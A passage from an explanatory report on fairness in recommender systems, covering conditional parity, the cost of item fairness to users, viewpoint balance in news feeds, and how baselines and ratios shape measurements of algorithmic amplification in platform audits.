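P(outcome | group = women, z) = P(outcome | group = men, z)

for every value of z, where z is whatever the decision may legitimately depend on. Suppose 80 of the men and 20 of the women on the job site hold an engineering licence, and the site shows only well-paid jobs to licence holders and only low-paid jobs to everyone else. Men then see eight well-paid jobs on average and women two, exactly as before, but conditional parity holds perfectly.

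Conditioning can reverse a conclusion. In 1973 the graduate division at Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, however, admissions showed a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women, who tended to apply to more competitive departments. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to conditional parity.

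The result depends on which attributes z includes. Ritov and colleagues warn that the test becomes meaningless if z includes a stand-in for the group, as a postcode can be for race in a segregated city. If the job site conditioned on current salary, it could justify showing women low-paid jobs on the grounds that their current jobs are low-paid. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) says that decision-makers can use conditional parity to game the system and produce a self-fulfilling prophecy. It recommends that domain experts or law officers choose the attributes, while legal scholars cited in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) would leave the choice to courts, case by case.

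*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) shows that the choice of controls can change a measured gap. When the language model Llama-3.1 picked a woman over a man for a job interview, the advertised wage was about 3% lower on average than when it picked the man. The gap reversed among jobs in the same state and occupation, and it disappeared with further controls, especially for job type. If the worry is that a recommender steers women into badly paid occupations, controlling for occupation is a poor choice because it removes the effect under study.

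Even with a sensible choice of z, comparing equally qualified people assumes either that they want the same jobs or that the site should act as if they did. It also takes the 80 male and 20 female licence holders as given, without accounting for whatever kept women from getting licences.

Another reply is to show jobs according to the interests users state. If 80 men and 20 women tick a box for senior roles, the site can show senior roles to those who ticked it and claim that it is doing what people asked. This respects users' choices, but it assumes that their preferences formed independently of the site and of past discrimination. A woman who has seen two well-paid jobs a day for a year may leave the box unticked because she thinks such jobs are out of reach. Asking people before they see any listings would remove the site's influence, but not that of earlier experience.

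An audit can also test users' preferences instead of asking about them. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) proposes auditing for envy-freeness, which means that every user prefers their own recommendations to anybody else's. The audit has to learn how users would respond to lists they don't normally get, and it aims to do this without making their experience worse. On the job site, this would mean showing some women the lists that men get. If those women apply for the well-paid jobs, the site can't defend the gap by saying that women weren't interested.

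Kim and colleagues argue that envy-freeness is too strict where qualifications matter, since an unqualified student may envy a qualified one without being discriminated against. Under their standard, two similarly qualified people must each either get an outcome similar to the other's or prefer their own outcome to some outcome similar to the other's. A qualified woman could therefore get fewer listings for well-paid jobs than an equally qualified man, but only if she preferred her list to one like his. The site needs evidence of that preference, and using clicks as evidence again raises the problem of where preferences come from.

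The last reply is to require parity for opportunities, such as jobs, housing and credit, and to recommend everything else according to users' tastes. Few people would object if men and women were recommended different films. Ritov and colleagues consider unconditional parity suitable for public resources, such as school places allocated by lottery regardless of background. For well-paid jobs, this reply depends on assuming that nearly everyone wants them, or that past exclusion has shaped people's apparent lack of interest so much that it should not count. For films, it depends on assuming that people's tastes are their own. The assumption about jobs is plausible for pay but less so for the kind of work. Some content is also hard to classify, such as news about a local election, which is partly a matter of taste and partly something citizens need.

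These replies work better together. A job site could require equal exposure to well-paid jobs among people with the same necessary qualifications, and choose which fields to recommend based on each person's stated interests. This is close to the "equal pay, different fields" feed in the table, which passes GG-F and fails GI-F. It would also address the kind of gap that *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (Rus, Luppes and colleagues, 2022) reports. A system trained on job-market texts recommended significantly lower-paid jobs to women until the researchers removed gender bias from its representations. But grouping jobs by pay alone would miss other patterns. Wu and colleagues describe a system that matches Black job seekers with Black-owned businesses and white job seekers with white employers, which could segregate a labour market even if pay were equal.

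### When fairness to items costs users little

Correcting exposure for items usually means showing some people things they like less. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, measure this cost by the worst-off user. They divide the value each person gets by the value of that person's favourite item, take the lowest result, and define

price of fairness = (lowest value without item fairness − lowest value with it) / lowest value without it

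In Greenwood and colleagues' model, how much users lose from equal exposure depends on how much their tastes differ. Suppose there are two songs, and half of the listeners value the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, while the other half have the opposite tastes. A service can recommend everyone their favourite, and both songs get equal exposure with no loss to listeners. If all listeners value the first song at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, equal exposure cuts their average value from 0.9 to 0.5, a loss of 44%. Greenwood and colleagues prove that for two groups with exactly opposite tastes over any number of items, the loss falls as the groups become closer in size.

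Greenwood and colleagues tested a fairness rule in a recommender for new computer science papers. Without the rule, more than 47% of papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of being recommended to anyone. They then guaranteed the worst-off paper a rising share of the most it could get. The worst-off reader lost little on average until that share reached about 90%, after which the loss rose steeply. Readers with similar interests lost more than a mixed group, so they advise applying such rules to all users together rather than within each subgroup.

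Their model recommends one item at a time, but most services show many. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) tested lists of one, five and ten items on film ratings, Amazon reviews and synthetic data. Fairness to producers barely reduced the average value to users when the list had one item, but the strictest rule reduced it by 15–25% when the list had ten. A plausible reason is that enough people usually like a given item when each person is shown only one, but the lower places in a longer list already hold weaker matches, and the losses add up. The study treated every place in the list as equally visible, so its figures may not apply to ranked feeds.

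Balancing exposure can also reduce revenue for the business that runs the service. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations*, guarantee each item and each type of user an adjustable share of what they would get under a rule designed only for their side. In simulations based on Amazon clothing reviews, two earlier methods that balanced items and users but ignored revenue lost about 38% of it. Guaranteeing both sides a 20% share kept the loss within 10%, but 20% is a low guarantee. The researchers drew the items' revenues at random, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts for a real shop.

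### Which users pay

Averages can hide how unevenly users lose out when a system promotes protected items. Farastu, Mattei and Burke (2022) point out in *Who Pays?* that some systems deliberately promote these items to people with varied tastes, because those people mind least. For example, a music service might have to place 100 songs by new artists among 100 listeners, half of whom are flexible and lose 1 unit of enjoyment per song, while the other half are choosy and lose 3.

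| Rule | Songs per flexible listener | Songs per choosy listener | Loss per flexible listener | Loss per choosy listener | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total loss | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Same number of songs for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 200 |
| Same loss for everyone | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 150 |

The rule with the smallest total loss places all of that loss on flexible listeners. If 80% of them were women, women would bear 80% of the loss from a rule meant to help artists. Giving everyone the same number of songs moves most of the loss to choosy listeners, and *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) similarly finds that pushing novelty equally on all users can hurt some of them more than others. *FairSort* (2024) aims for the last row, with the same recommendation quality for every user and a minimum below which nobody's may fall. In this example, equalising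 the loss makes the total 50% larger than under the first rule, which may be acceptable to avoid penalising people with broad tastes.

Assigning new songs to the listeners who lose least from them also gives listeners a reason to misrepresent their tastes. A flexible listener who plays only one genre for a while may look choosy and avoid the new songs, leaving the other 49 to take slightly more than two each. Farastu and colleagues call this bossiness, a term from allocation theory. A false profile also brings worse recommendations, so pretending helps the listener only when they would otherwise lose more. One remedy is to include a minimum number of protected items in every list, although users may learn to skip them. Another is to cap how much any one person can lose. The capping methods that Farastu and colleagues discuss calculate everyone's recommendations at once, whereas a live service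 has to produce each list when its user arrives.

A service has no record of a new user's tastes, so it has to estimate them. Suppose half of a service's known listeners value songs A, B and C at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other half at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The service's estimate for a newcomer is the average: 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Newcomers like song B no more than anyone else does, but this estimate puts it at 40% of the value of a favourite, compared with 22% for a known listener. A system protecting its worst-off user will therefore tend to send B to newcomers. Greenwood and colleagues prove that in the worst case, item fairness can make the damage from such wrong estimates almost total. In their test with computer science papers, item fairness did not increase the damage on average, because readers with unknown tastes were already getting poor recommendations without it.

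Protecting the worst-off individual doesn't necessarily close gaps between groups. Seputis and colleagues grouped users by characteristics such as favourite film genre. Whether the system maximised value for the average user or for the worst-off user, disadvantaged groups got recommendations 20–40% less relevant than advantaged ones. Optimising for the worst-served groups narrowed the gap with little loss to the others. The groups were based mostly on taste, and the researchers did not test whether the same holds for groups defined by sex, age or race.

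## A mixture of viewpoints for each group

The mixture standard requires each user group to see both content it prefers and content it doesn't. In politics, left-wing and right-wing readers would each see some co-partisan content, which favours their own side, and some cross-partisan content, which favours the other. The standard rules out a feed that gives two groups equal reach by showing both the same one-sided content.

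The usual model is the Fairness Doctrine, which the US Federal Communications Commission applied to radio and television from 1949 to 1987. Broadcasters had to cover controversial issues of public importance and air contrasting views. They did not have to give each side equal time, and one programme could balance another. Activists used the doctrine against racist broadcasters, but it also helped the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment. A regulator could judge a station's output as a whole because the station sent everyone the same programmes, but a personalised feed differs from user to user, so somebody has to check the mixture for each user or group.

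### Choosing whom to recruit

Garimella, Parotsidis and colleagues (2017), in *Balancing information exposure in social networks*, treat the mixture as a recruitment problem. Two opposing campaigns are already spreading through a social network, and a platform can recruit a limited number of extra people to start posting for one side or the other. Each time someone passes a campaign's message on, each of their followers has one chance of passing it on too, with a fixed probability. The platform tries to maximise

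Φ = expected number of users reached by both campaigns or by neither

Suppose a network has 100 users and two campaigns each reach 40 of them, with 10 users seeing both. Then 30 users have seen only side 1, 30 have seen only side 2, and 30 have seen neither. The score counts users who have seen both sides or neither, so it starts at 40. If side 2 adds a recruit who reaches 20 of the users who have seen only side 1, the score rises to 60. But if the same recruit also reaches 25 of the users who had seen neither side, the score falls to 35, below the original 40.

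Finding the best recruits is NP-hard, meaning that a fast exact method would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The simplest argument uses the case where everyone in the network has already seen side 2. The platform then only has to spread side 1 as widely as possible, which researchers already knew was NP-hard.

Garimella and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that even deciding whether perfect balance is possible is NP-hard. Their proof uses the set cover problem, which asks whether k sets from a given collection can cover every element of a larger set. They turn each element into a user who has seen only side 2, and each set into a possible recruit whose posts reach exactly the users in that set. Finding recruits who balance everybody then means finding a cover, though the full proof adds extra users to block shortcuts.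 Unless P = NP, it follows that no fast algorithm can keep the number of one-sided users within a fixed multiple of the minimum, because the minimum is zero when perfect balance is possible, and so is any multiple of it.

Maximising the number of balanced users is easier to approximate. Among users whom a campaign already reaches, an extra recruit never lowers the number who are balanced, and each adds no more than the same recruit would have added earlier. Picking the most helpful recruit at each step therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result for these users. The users whom neither campaign reaches all stay balanced if the platform recruits no one. No plan can score higher than the sum of these two best results, so the better of recruiting step by step and recruiting no one achieves at least (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32%, of the best possible score.

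In practice, simple methods do much better than doing nothing. Garimella and colleagues simulated campaigns on six Twitter topics, including Brexit, abortion, and iPhone versus Samsung. When the two sides' messages spread independently, their algorithm Hedge left on average about half as many users reached by only one side as recruiting the most-followed accounts did. They estimated the probabilities of spread from past retweets, so people who read a post without sharing it count as unreached.

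### Does seeing neither side count as balance?

Under this objective, someone who has never heard of a dispute is as balanced as someone who has read both sides, so a platform would get a perfect score if it removed the topic.

Counting users who have seen neither side as balanced makes some sense if the platform's aim is to avoid tilting people. Someone with no interest in phones loses nothing by missing the argument between iPhone and Samsung users, and hearing only one company's case could mislead them. It makes much less sense for an election. A broadcaster that ignored an important public issue would have failed the first half of the Fairness Doctrine, even if it favored neither side. Reporting the number of users who saw both sides separately from the number who saw neither would avoid the confusion. In the example above, those numbers are 10 and 30 out of 100, which suggests much less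 balance than the combined figure of 40.

### A platform that wants engagement

Garimella and colleagues assume that the platform wants balance. Schoeffer, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Online Platforms and the Fair Exposure Problem under Homophily*, instead study a platform that wants engagement and has to accept balance as a constraint. Their model works as follows:

- There are two user groups, A and B, and two articles, a and b. Members of A tend to like article a more, and members of B tend to like article b more.
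- In the first round, the platform chooses what share of each group sees article a. The rest see article b.
- A user clicks if the value of liking the article, times the chance of liking it, is at least the cost of reading it.
- If the user likes the article, it passes to a new user in the next round. This person is more likely than not to belong to the same group, which is how the model represents homophily. If the user doesn't like the article, it stops there.
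- The platform maximises total likes over all rounds, but controls only the first.

Without a fairness rule, the platform always shows everyone in a group the same article, because total likes are a linear function of the proportion of each group shown each article, so no mixture gets more likes than the best single article. That article may not be the one the group prefers. Suppose 40% of B would like article b and 38% would like a, while 90% of A would like a and only 10% would like b, and 40% of shares cross between the groups. Showing b to 100 members of B produces about 51 likes over two rounds. Showing them a produces about 60, because members of A are much more likely to like the copies shared with them. However, it is never best to show both groups the article they like less.

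Schoeffer and colleagues then add a rule with two conditions:

lower limit ≤ (A's likes of a) / (B's likes of b) ≤ upper limit

lower limit ≤ (A's likes of b) / (B's likes of a) ≤ upper limit

They call this fair exposure, but the rule uses likes, so in this report's terms it balances engagement. Suppose 100 members of each group arrive in each of two rounds. In group A, 60% would like *a* and 20% would like *b*. In group B, 20% would like *a* and 40% would like *b*. Four-fifths of shares stay within the group, and the limits are 0.6 and 1.6.

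| First-round feed | A's likes of a and b | B's likes of b and a | Total likes | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own article only | 88.8 and 1.6 | 52.8 and 2.4 | 145.6 | No |
| Best feed under the rule: 5% of A see b, all of B see b | 84.6 and 2.7 | 52.9 and 2.3 | 142.5 | Yes |
| Half and half for everyone | 45.6 and 12.4 | 27.2 and 12.8 | 98.0 | No |

The best permitted feed is almost completely segregated. The half-and-half feed fails because A's members like their own article more than B's members like theirs. If the two groups had mirror-image preferences, showing each group only its own article would make both ratios 1 and pass under any limits. A regulator who wants each group to see a mixture should therefore set a minimum share of each group's exposure for each article, rather than limit the ratio of likes between groups.

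The table also shows that only members of A see a different article because of the rule, while all of B still get the one that suits the platform. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that the best feed under their rule can take this form, and that the group with only one article may get the one it likes less. They describe one group as bearing the burden of fairness and the other as serving the platform's search for clicks. This would be particularly awkward before a referendum, because only one side's voters would get a mixture.

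A stricter rule would keep both groups' exposure equal and constant in every round. This is possible only if the groups' sizes, tastes and homophily satisfy an exact equation, which they almost never will. The platform also can't fully control what happens after the first round. A small group that mixes a lot with a large one can end up seeing more of the other side's article, even if the platform first showed the small group its own side's article.

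In simulations fitted to Facebook data, the platform lost almost no clicks under the looser rule in most trials. Judging by the table, this may be mainly because the rule requires so little, so the result may not indicate how many clicks the platform would lose with a real mixture.

### Four theories of what the mixture is for

The mixtures described so far have had two sides and no particular purpose. News organisations have to decide which views to include and in what proportions, and their choice depends on what they think news should do for a democracy. The media-law scholar Natali Helberger distinguished four theories of democracy that lead to different recommenders. Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues (2020) turned these theories into measurements in *Recommenders with a mission*.

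Under the liberal theory, citizens know best what they need, and a feed of cat videos is acceptable if they chose it. Under the participatory theory, citizens are expected to take part in public life, so they need to know about the same main topics and hear the main political views in proportion to how common those views are. The deliberative theory emphasizes debate between opposing views on equal terms. Under the critical theory, the aim is to challenge existing power by promoting people and opinions that usually go unheard.

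Vrijenhoek and colleagues derive five measures from these theories. Calibration is how closely recommendations match a reader's tastes, in subject and in style. Fragmentation is how little the stories shown to different readers overlap. Activation is the strength of emotion in the articles. Representation is how closely the mix of opinions matches a target, and alternative voices is how often people from minority groups appear.

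| Theory | Match to reader's tastes | Overlap between readers | Emotion | Mix of opinions | Minority voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Close | Low | No target | No target | No target |
| Participatory | Close in style, loose in subject | High | Medium | Proportional | Medium |
| Deliberative | No target | High | Low | Equal | No target |
| Critical | No target | No target | High | Reversed | High |

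Three of the four theories set a target for the mix of opinions, each a different one. If 70% of the available articles support a new tax, the participatory target is 70% support, the deliberative target is 50% and the critical target is 30%. An editor can't call a feed balanced without choosing one of these targets. Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't consider any of the theories better than the others and leave the choice to each media company.

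### Measuring distance from the target

These measures used different scales, and most ignored the order of the articles. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, replaced them with a single calculation. It compares the target shares, P, with the shares in the recommended list, Q, after weighting each article by its position:

distance = √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread: H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). The full formula is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it equals 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The default position weight is 1/rank, which falls faster than the logarithmic curve described earlier.

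For example, suppose a list has two articles in favour of the tax, followed by two against. The weights are 1, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25, so the supporting articles get 1.50 out of 2.08, or 72% of the exposure. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the distances are:

| Target | Support and opposition | Distance with position weights | Distance without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 70% and 30% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
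| Equal | 50% and 50% | 0.19 | 0 |
| Reversed | 30% and 70% | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Someone who simply counted articles would call this list a perfect deliberative feed, but the position weights make it an almost perfect participatory one.

The calculation also detects the echo chamber described earlier, in which each reader sees only one side but the app's total exposure is split equally. Each reader's list is 0.56 from the equal target, so the average distance is also 0.56.

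A large distance is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which way the mix differs. The researchers tested six recommenders on data from Microsoft News and measured how far the mix of political actors in each one's recommendations was from the mix in the available articles. The four neural recommenders scored 0.12 to 0.14, a list of the most popular articles scored 0.13, and a random list scored 0.26. The researchers treat a high score as desirable under the critical theory, which would make the random list the best of the six, but they don't recommend using it for that purpose.

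In the tax example, a list that reverses the 70:30 split is 0.34 away from the available articles, but a list with no opposing articles is 0.41 away. Rewarding distance would therefore favour excluding the minority view over promoting it. Measuring closeness to the reversed target, as in the table, avoids this problem.

The formula also treats all viewpoints as equally different, so replacing a far-left party with a moderate left-wing one changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right one. For the test, Vrijenhoek and colleagues labelled people as minority voices if the software could not link them to a Wikipedia page, which they acknowledge is a large oversimplification.

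### Settled facts, extra sides and fringe views

False balance means giving two positions similar weight when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one of them. For example, large studies have found that vaccines don't cause autism, but an equal target would give the claim that they do five articles out of ten. A proportional target would give it three if 30% of the available articles made the claim, and its supporters could raise that share by publishing more. Under the both-or-neither objective, someone who has read only the accurate article counts as unbalanced, so the platform improves its score by sending them the false one.

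None of these formulas includes accuracy, so a platform has to avoid promoting false claims by choosing which questions the formulas apply to. A platform could require a mixture on whether schools should make vaccination compulsory, which is partly a dispute about values, but not on whether vaccines cause autism. Schoeffer and colleagues also think that fair-exposure rules should not apply to all content, given the amount of disinformation online. This seems right, but it gives somebody the power to decide which questions are settled, and a mistake could exclude a correct view.

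Many disputes have more than two sides. In a debate about high rents, some people want more building, others want rent controls and others want housing subsidies. *Balancing spreads of influence in a social network* (Becker, Corò and colleagues, 2019) extends the recruitment problem to any fixed number of campaigns. Users count as balanced if they see posts from at least a chosen number of campaigns, or from none. If every campaign's posts spread along the same paths, a fast algorithm can still guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible score.

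The problem gets much harder if the campaigns spread differently and users have to see at least three of them. Becker and colleagues prove a guarantee for three, but it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of users, so in a network of 10,000 people it is on the order of 1% of the best score. If users have to see at least four, no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best score, provided that certain one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

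Deciding how to divide opinions into sides may be a bigger problem for an editor than computing the feed. If the categories are "for the tax", "against it because of the cost" and "against it on principle", equal shares give opponents two-thirds of the exposure. Merging the last two categories cuts that to half. Under an equal target, a group can therefore gain exposure by getting its position split into several categories, but under a proportional target its total exposure stays the same.

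The targets differ even more in how they treat fringe views. Suppose 58% of articles support a policy, 40% oppose it and 2% blame it on a secret conspiracy. Equal shares would give the conspiracy theory a third of all exposure, while proportional shares would give it one article in fifty, so most readers of a ten-article list would not see it. A reversed target would presumably give it the most exposure. The critical theory is meant to help marginalised people, not every unpopular claim, but a measure based only on the shares of opinions doesn't distinguish the two. The separate measure of minority voices helps, although it counts an article that attacks a member of a minority group the same as one that quotes them sympathetically.

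### Do people read the mixture?

Readers may not want a mixture of viewpoints. Under the liberal theory, that is reason enough not to impose one. Under the other theories, an editor may override readers' tastes, but the mixture achieves little if people skip the unfamiliar articles.

Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, tested recommendations with varied viewpoints on Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator. They compared articles by how each one framed its subject, meaning what it presented as the problem, the causes, the moral judgement and the remedy. Software estimated these from an article's opening, middle and closing paragraphs. The trial covered 2,076 users who often clicked on recommendations. For two weeks, three recommended opinion pieces appeared below each of 24 articles, 18 of which were about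 coronavirus. One randomly chosen group got the most relevant pieces, and the other got the pieces with the most varied viewpoints.

| Measure | Most relevant | Most varied | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per set of three | 0.31 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Clicks per recommended article | 0.11 | 0.087 | No |

Readers who opened the varied pieces finished them and marked them as favourites about as often as the other group did. Mulder and colleagues conclude that reading behaviour was largely comparable, but this slightly overstates the similarity, because both click measures fell by about a fifth. The result for single articles does not contradict the result for sets, since the two measure almost the same thing.

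However, readers may not have been avoiding other viewpoints. The varied lists ignored relevance when choosing among articles on the same topic, which cut the average relevance score from 0.58 to 0.27 in an earlier test without users. Readers may have skipped these articles because they were less related to what they had just read. Presentation may also have mattered, since articles with a thumbnail got significantly more clicks within the varied group. The system also had no data on readers' political opinions, so a "varied" article differed from the others in framing but may still have matched the reader's views. The trial therefore shows that people will read differently framed articles, but not that they will read views they disagree with.

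A smaller Swiss experiment addresses that question more directly. In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues built a news app and surveyed its users' political positions. They gave each article the average position of its readers, with extra weight for those who liked it. For five weeks, each user got either articles close to their own position, articles from across the political spectrum, or the newest articles. The average distance between users' positions and those of the articles they read was 0.21 in the narrow group, 0.43 in the diverse group and 0.35 in the chronological group. App use did not differ significantly between the groups, so people with the diverse feed did read articles further from their own views.

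Those users also reported more tolerance of opposing opinions than the chronological group, especially if they were conservative. This is encouraging because an earlier study cited by Heitz and colleagues found that opposing views can harden people's positions. But the evidence for greater tolerance is weak. It comes from one survey question after the trial, and the diverse group had only 28 of the 151 people in the final sample. The researchers had recruited 265 people and dropped most of those who used the app too little, which could have removed users who disliked their feed.

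Users in the three groups did not rate the diversity of their news differently, and the Blendle readers did not know about their experiment. People in both trials therefore had no reason to resent the mixture. Users might react differently if a platform announced such a mixture or had to provide it by law.

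## Choosing the baseline and designing the audit

The measured effect of a feed depends on the baseline. In the Swiss trial, the diverse feed roughly doubled the distance between people's own positions and what they read compared with the narrow feed, but increased it by only 23% compared with the newest articles. Any claim that a feed favours one side also depends on the baseline researchers choose, because a mix of posts can be skewed only relative to one.

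### One feed under five baselines

Suppose 40% of the political posts in a user's algorithmic feed lean right and the rest lean left. She follows five right-leaning accounts that each post eight times a day and 15 left-leaning accounts that each post four times a day. Across the whole platform, 32% of political posts lean right. In her country, 50% of voters support the right, and she says she would like 20% of her political posts to lean right.

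| Baseline | Right-leaning share of baseline | Amplification | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| All available posts | 32% | +25% | +8 |
| Accounts she follows, counted equally | 25% | +60% | +15 |
| The population's views | 50% | −20% | −10 |
| Her stated wishes | 20% | +100% | +20 |

The feed is balanced under one baseline, favours the left under another, and favours the right under the other three.

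Researchers who study X mostly use the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. It is a real alternative that users can switch to, but it isn't neutral. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models an account's visibility in such a feed as proportional to how much it posts, which is how five accounts can fill 40% of a user's feed. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, add that a chronological feed has no defence against spam, and that one showing every new item would be useless on YouTube, Spotify or Google News. On Facebook, somebody would first have to decide whether it includes posts from groups and posts that friends have commented on.

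Counting each followed account equally, whether it posts hourly or once a month, removes the reward for frequent posting. However, the user may have followed the busy accounts because she wants to read a lot from them.

Both of these baselines depend on whom she follows, which the algorithm has already influenced. Lum and Lazovich simulated this problem in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). They created 100 accounts with statistically identical interests and gave some of them an arbitrary boost in the ranking. At each step, every user had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. After 50 steps, the boosted accounts showed no amplification relative to a chronological feed, however strong the boost was, because users by then followed so many of them that the chronological feed had the same bias. When the first 50 steps had no boost, a strong boost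 afterwards gave those accounts about four times as many views as the chronological feed did. Real people choose whom to follow more carefully, so the bias may not cancel out as completely. Still, an amplification of 0% doesn't prove that a platform has treated an account neutrally in the past.

Using all available posts as the baseline avoids the problem of follows but makes the result easy to manipulate. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that flooding a platform with a type of content can lower that content's measured amplification. Suppose 3,200 of the platform's 10,000 political posts lean right, and somebody adds another 3,200 right-leaning posts that nobody sees. The right-leaning share of the pool rises from 32% to 48%, and measured amplification in the user's feed falls from +25% to −17.5%, although her feed hasn't changed.

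The population's views are harder to manipulate in this way, and they make some sense as a baseline if the worry is that a platform could tilt an election. But many voters never post, and a platform's users can differ a lot from the electorate. A feed that matched the vote would also override the choices of someone who deliberately follows mostly left-wing accounts. Many subjects have no vote or poll to match.

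A baseline built from users' stated wishes respects their choices better than one built from clicks, but researchers have to collect those wishes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, showed each Twitter user about 20 posts from their algorithmic and chronological feeds and asked whether they wanted to see posts like these. The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts each user rated highest. It was less partisan than Twitter's algorithmic feed, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. A feed can therefore match what people say they want and still be one-sided. The pool of posts was also small, and users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if it had contained more of them.

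Lum and Lazovich prefer not to use a baseline. For harmful content, they suggest counting how many people see it, regardless of what another feed would have shown them. For fairness, they suggest comparing groups' exposure directly and checking separately that readers are satisfied. These measures don't depend on follows, but comparing groups' exposure still assumes a standard, usually equal shares. *Lecture II* (2024), on communicative justice, instead defines amplification by the extent to which a system shortlists an item and the weight it gives the item on those shortlists. Outsiders rarely have the records needed to measure this, and a weight is high or low only relative to the weights of other items.

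The right baseline depends on the question. A user who wants to know what the algorithm changes should compare her feed with the chronological one. A local newspaper that suspects an aggregator of leaving it out needs a baseline that includes all available articles, because readers may never have had a chance to follow the paper.

### Ratios, differences and rare content

There are two common ways to compare a feed with its baseline:

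amplification = 100 × (rate in algorithmic feed / rate in baseline − 1)

additive difference = rate in algorithmic feed − rate in baseline

An amplification ratio can make a small change in rare content look large. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) found that X's algorithmic feed amplified toxic posts by 39.2% and political posts by 14.2%. Toxic posts made up only 3.9% of the chronological feed and political posts 38.0%, so the increases amount to about 15 more toxic posts and 54 more political posts per 1,000.

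The difference has the opposite weakness, because it can make a serious change look trivial. If death threats rise from one post in 1,000 to three, the difference is only 0.2 percentage points, but the rate has tripled.

The ratio is also unstable in small samples. If someone sees 50 posts in each feed, about two in the chronological feed will typically be toxic, so one extra toxic post in the other feed means an amplification of 50%. If the chronological feed contains none, the ratio is undefined. Morosini and colleagues therefore average the rates over days and accounts before dividing. When they analyse single days for single accounts, they use the difference instead.

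Even for common content, a ratio can make the same shift look different for each side. If the right's share of a feed rises from 80% to 90% and the left's falls from 20% to 10%, the right's amplification is +12.5% and the left's is −50%. Reporting the baseline rate with the ratio prevents most of these misunderstandings, since readers can then calculate the difference.

Studies also define the "rate" differently. Morosini and colleagues use the share of posts in a feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the amplification ratio, uses reach, the share of users who see at least one post from a set on a given day. It counts a post as seen when at least half of it stays on the screen for half a second. If half of users each see one of a party's posts in the chronological feed, and half each see ten in the algorithmic feed,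 the party's reach is the same in both feeds and its amplification is 0%.

A group's reach also isn't the sum of its members' reach, because their audiences can overlap. Suppose two politicians each reach 10 users in both feeds, but they reach the same 10 in the chronological feed and two entirely separate sets of 10 in the algorithmic feed. Neither politician is amplified, but the group's reach rises from 10 users to 20, an amplification of 100%. Huszár and colleagues found that comparing parties as groups and comparing their individual politicians led to different conclusions for this reason, so a claim that an algorithm favours a party should specify which comparison it is based on.

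### Switching feeds changes more than the order

Algorithmic and chronological feeds usually draw on different posts, so amplification relative to a chronological feed doesn't measure the effect of ranking alone, though it is often described that way. X's algorithmic feed, for example, includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which appear in the chronological feed only if someone the user follows reposts them.

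Suppose 40% of the political posts from accounts a user follows lean right, compared with 60% of those the system gathers from elsewhere. If the algorithmic feed takes half of its political posts from each source and orders them at random, 50% will lean right. Relative to a baseline of followed accounts, that is an amplification of 25%, even though the ranking favours neither side.

Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio measures the whole change from switching feeds. This is what matters to someone deciding which feed to use. An engineer trying to fix an imbalance needs to know whether it arises when the system gathers candidate posts or when it ranks them. To find out, the engineer would have to compare the ranked order with a random order of the same candidates. Outside auditors normally don't have the list of candidates.

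### What each kind of audit can establish

Audits differ in whose feeds they observe and how much the researchers control.

| Design | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment run by a platform | The difference a feed makes to large random samples of real users | What would happen if everybody's feed changed |
| Browser extension with recruited users | How two feeds differ for the same person at the same time | What people who refuse to install it see |
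| Donated browsing data | What real people opened over months | What the service recommended and they ignored |
| Scripted sock puppets | How recommendations respond to a chosen pattern of behaviour | Whether real users behave that way |
| Accounts driven by AI agents | How recommendations respond to a displayed trait under a fixed, varied pattern of behaviour | How large the effect is for ordinary users |

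Experiments run by platforms produce the best data. When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random sample of 4% of the other accounts. Because the assignment was random, the comparison isn't skewed by different kinds of people choosing different feeds.

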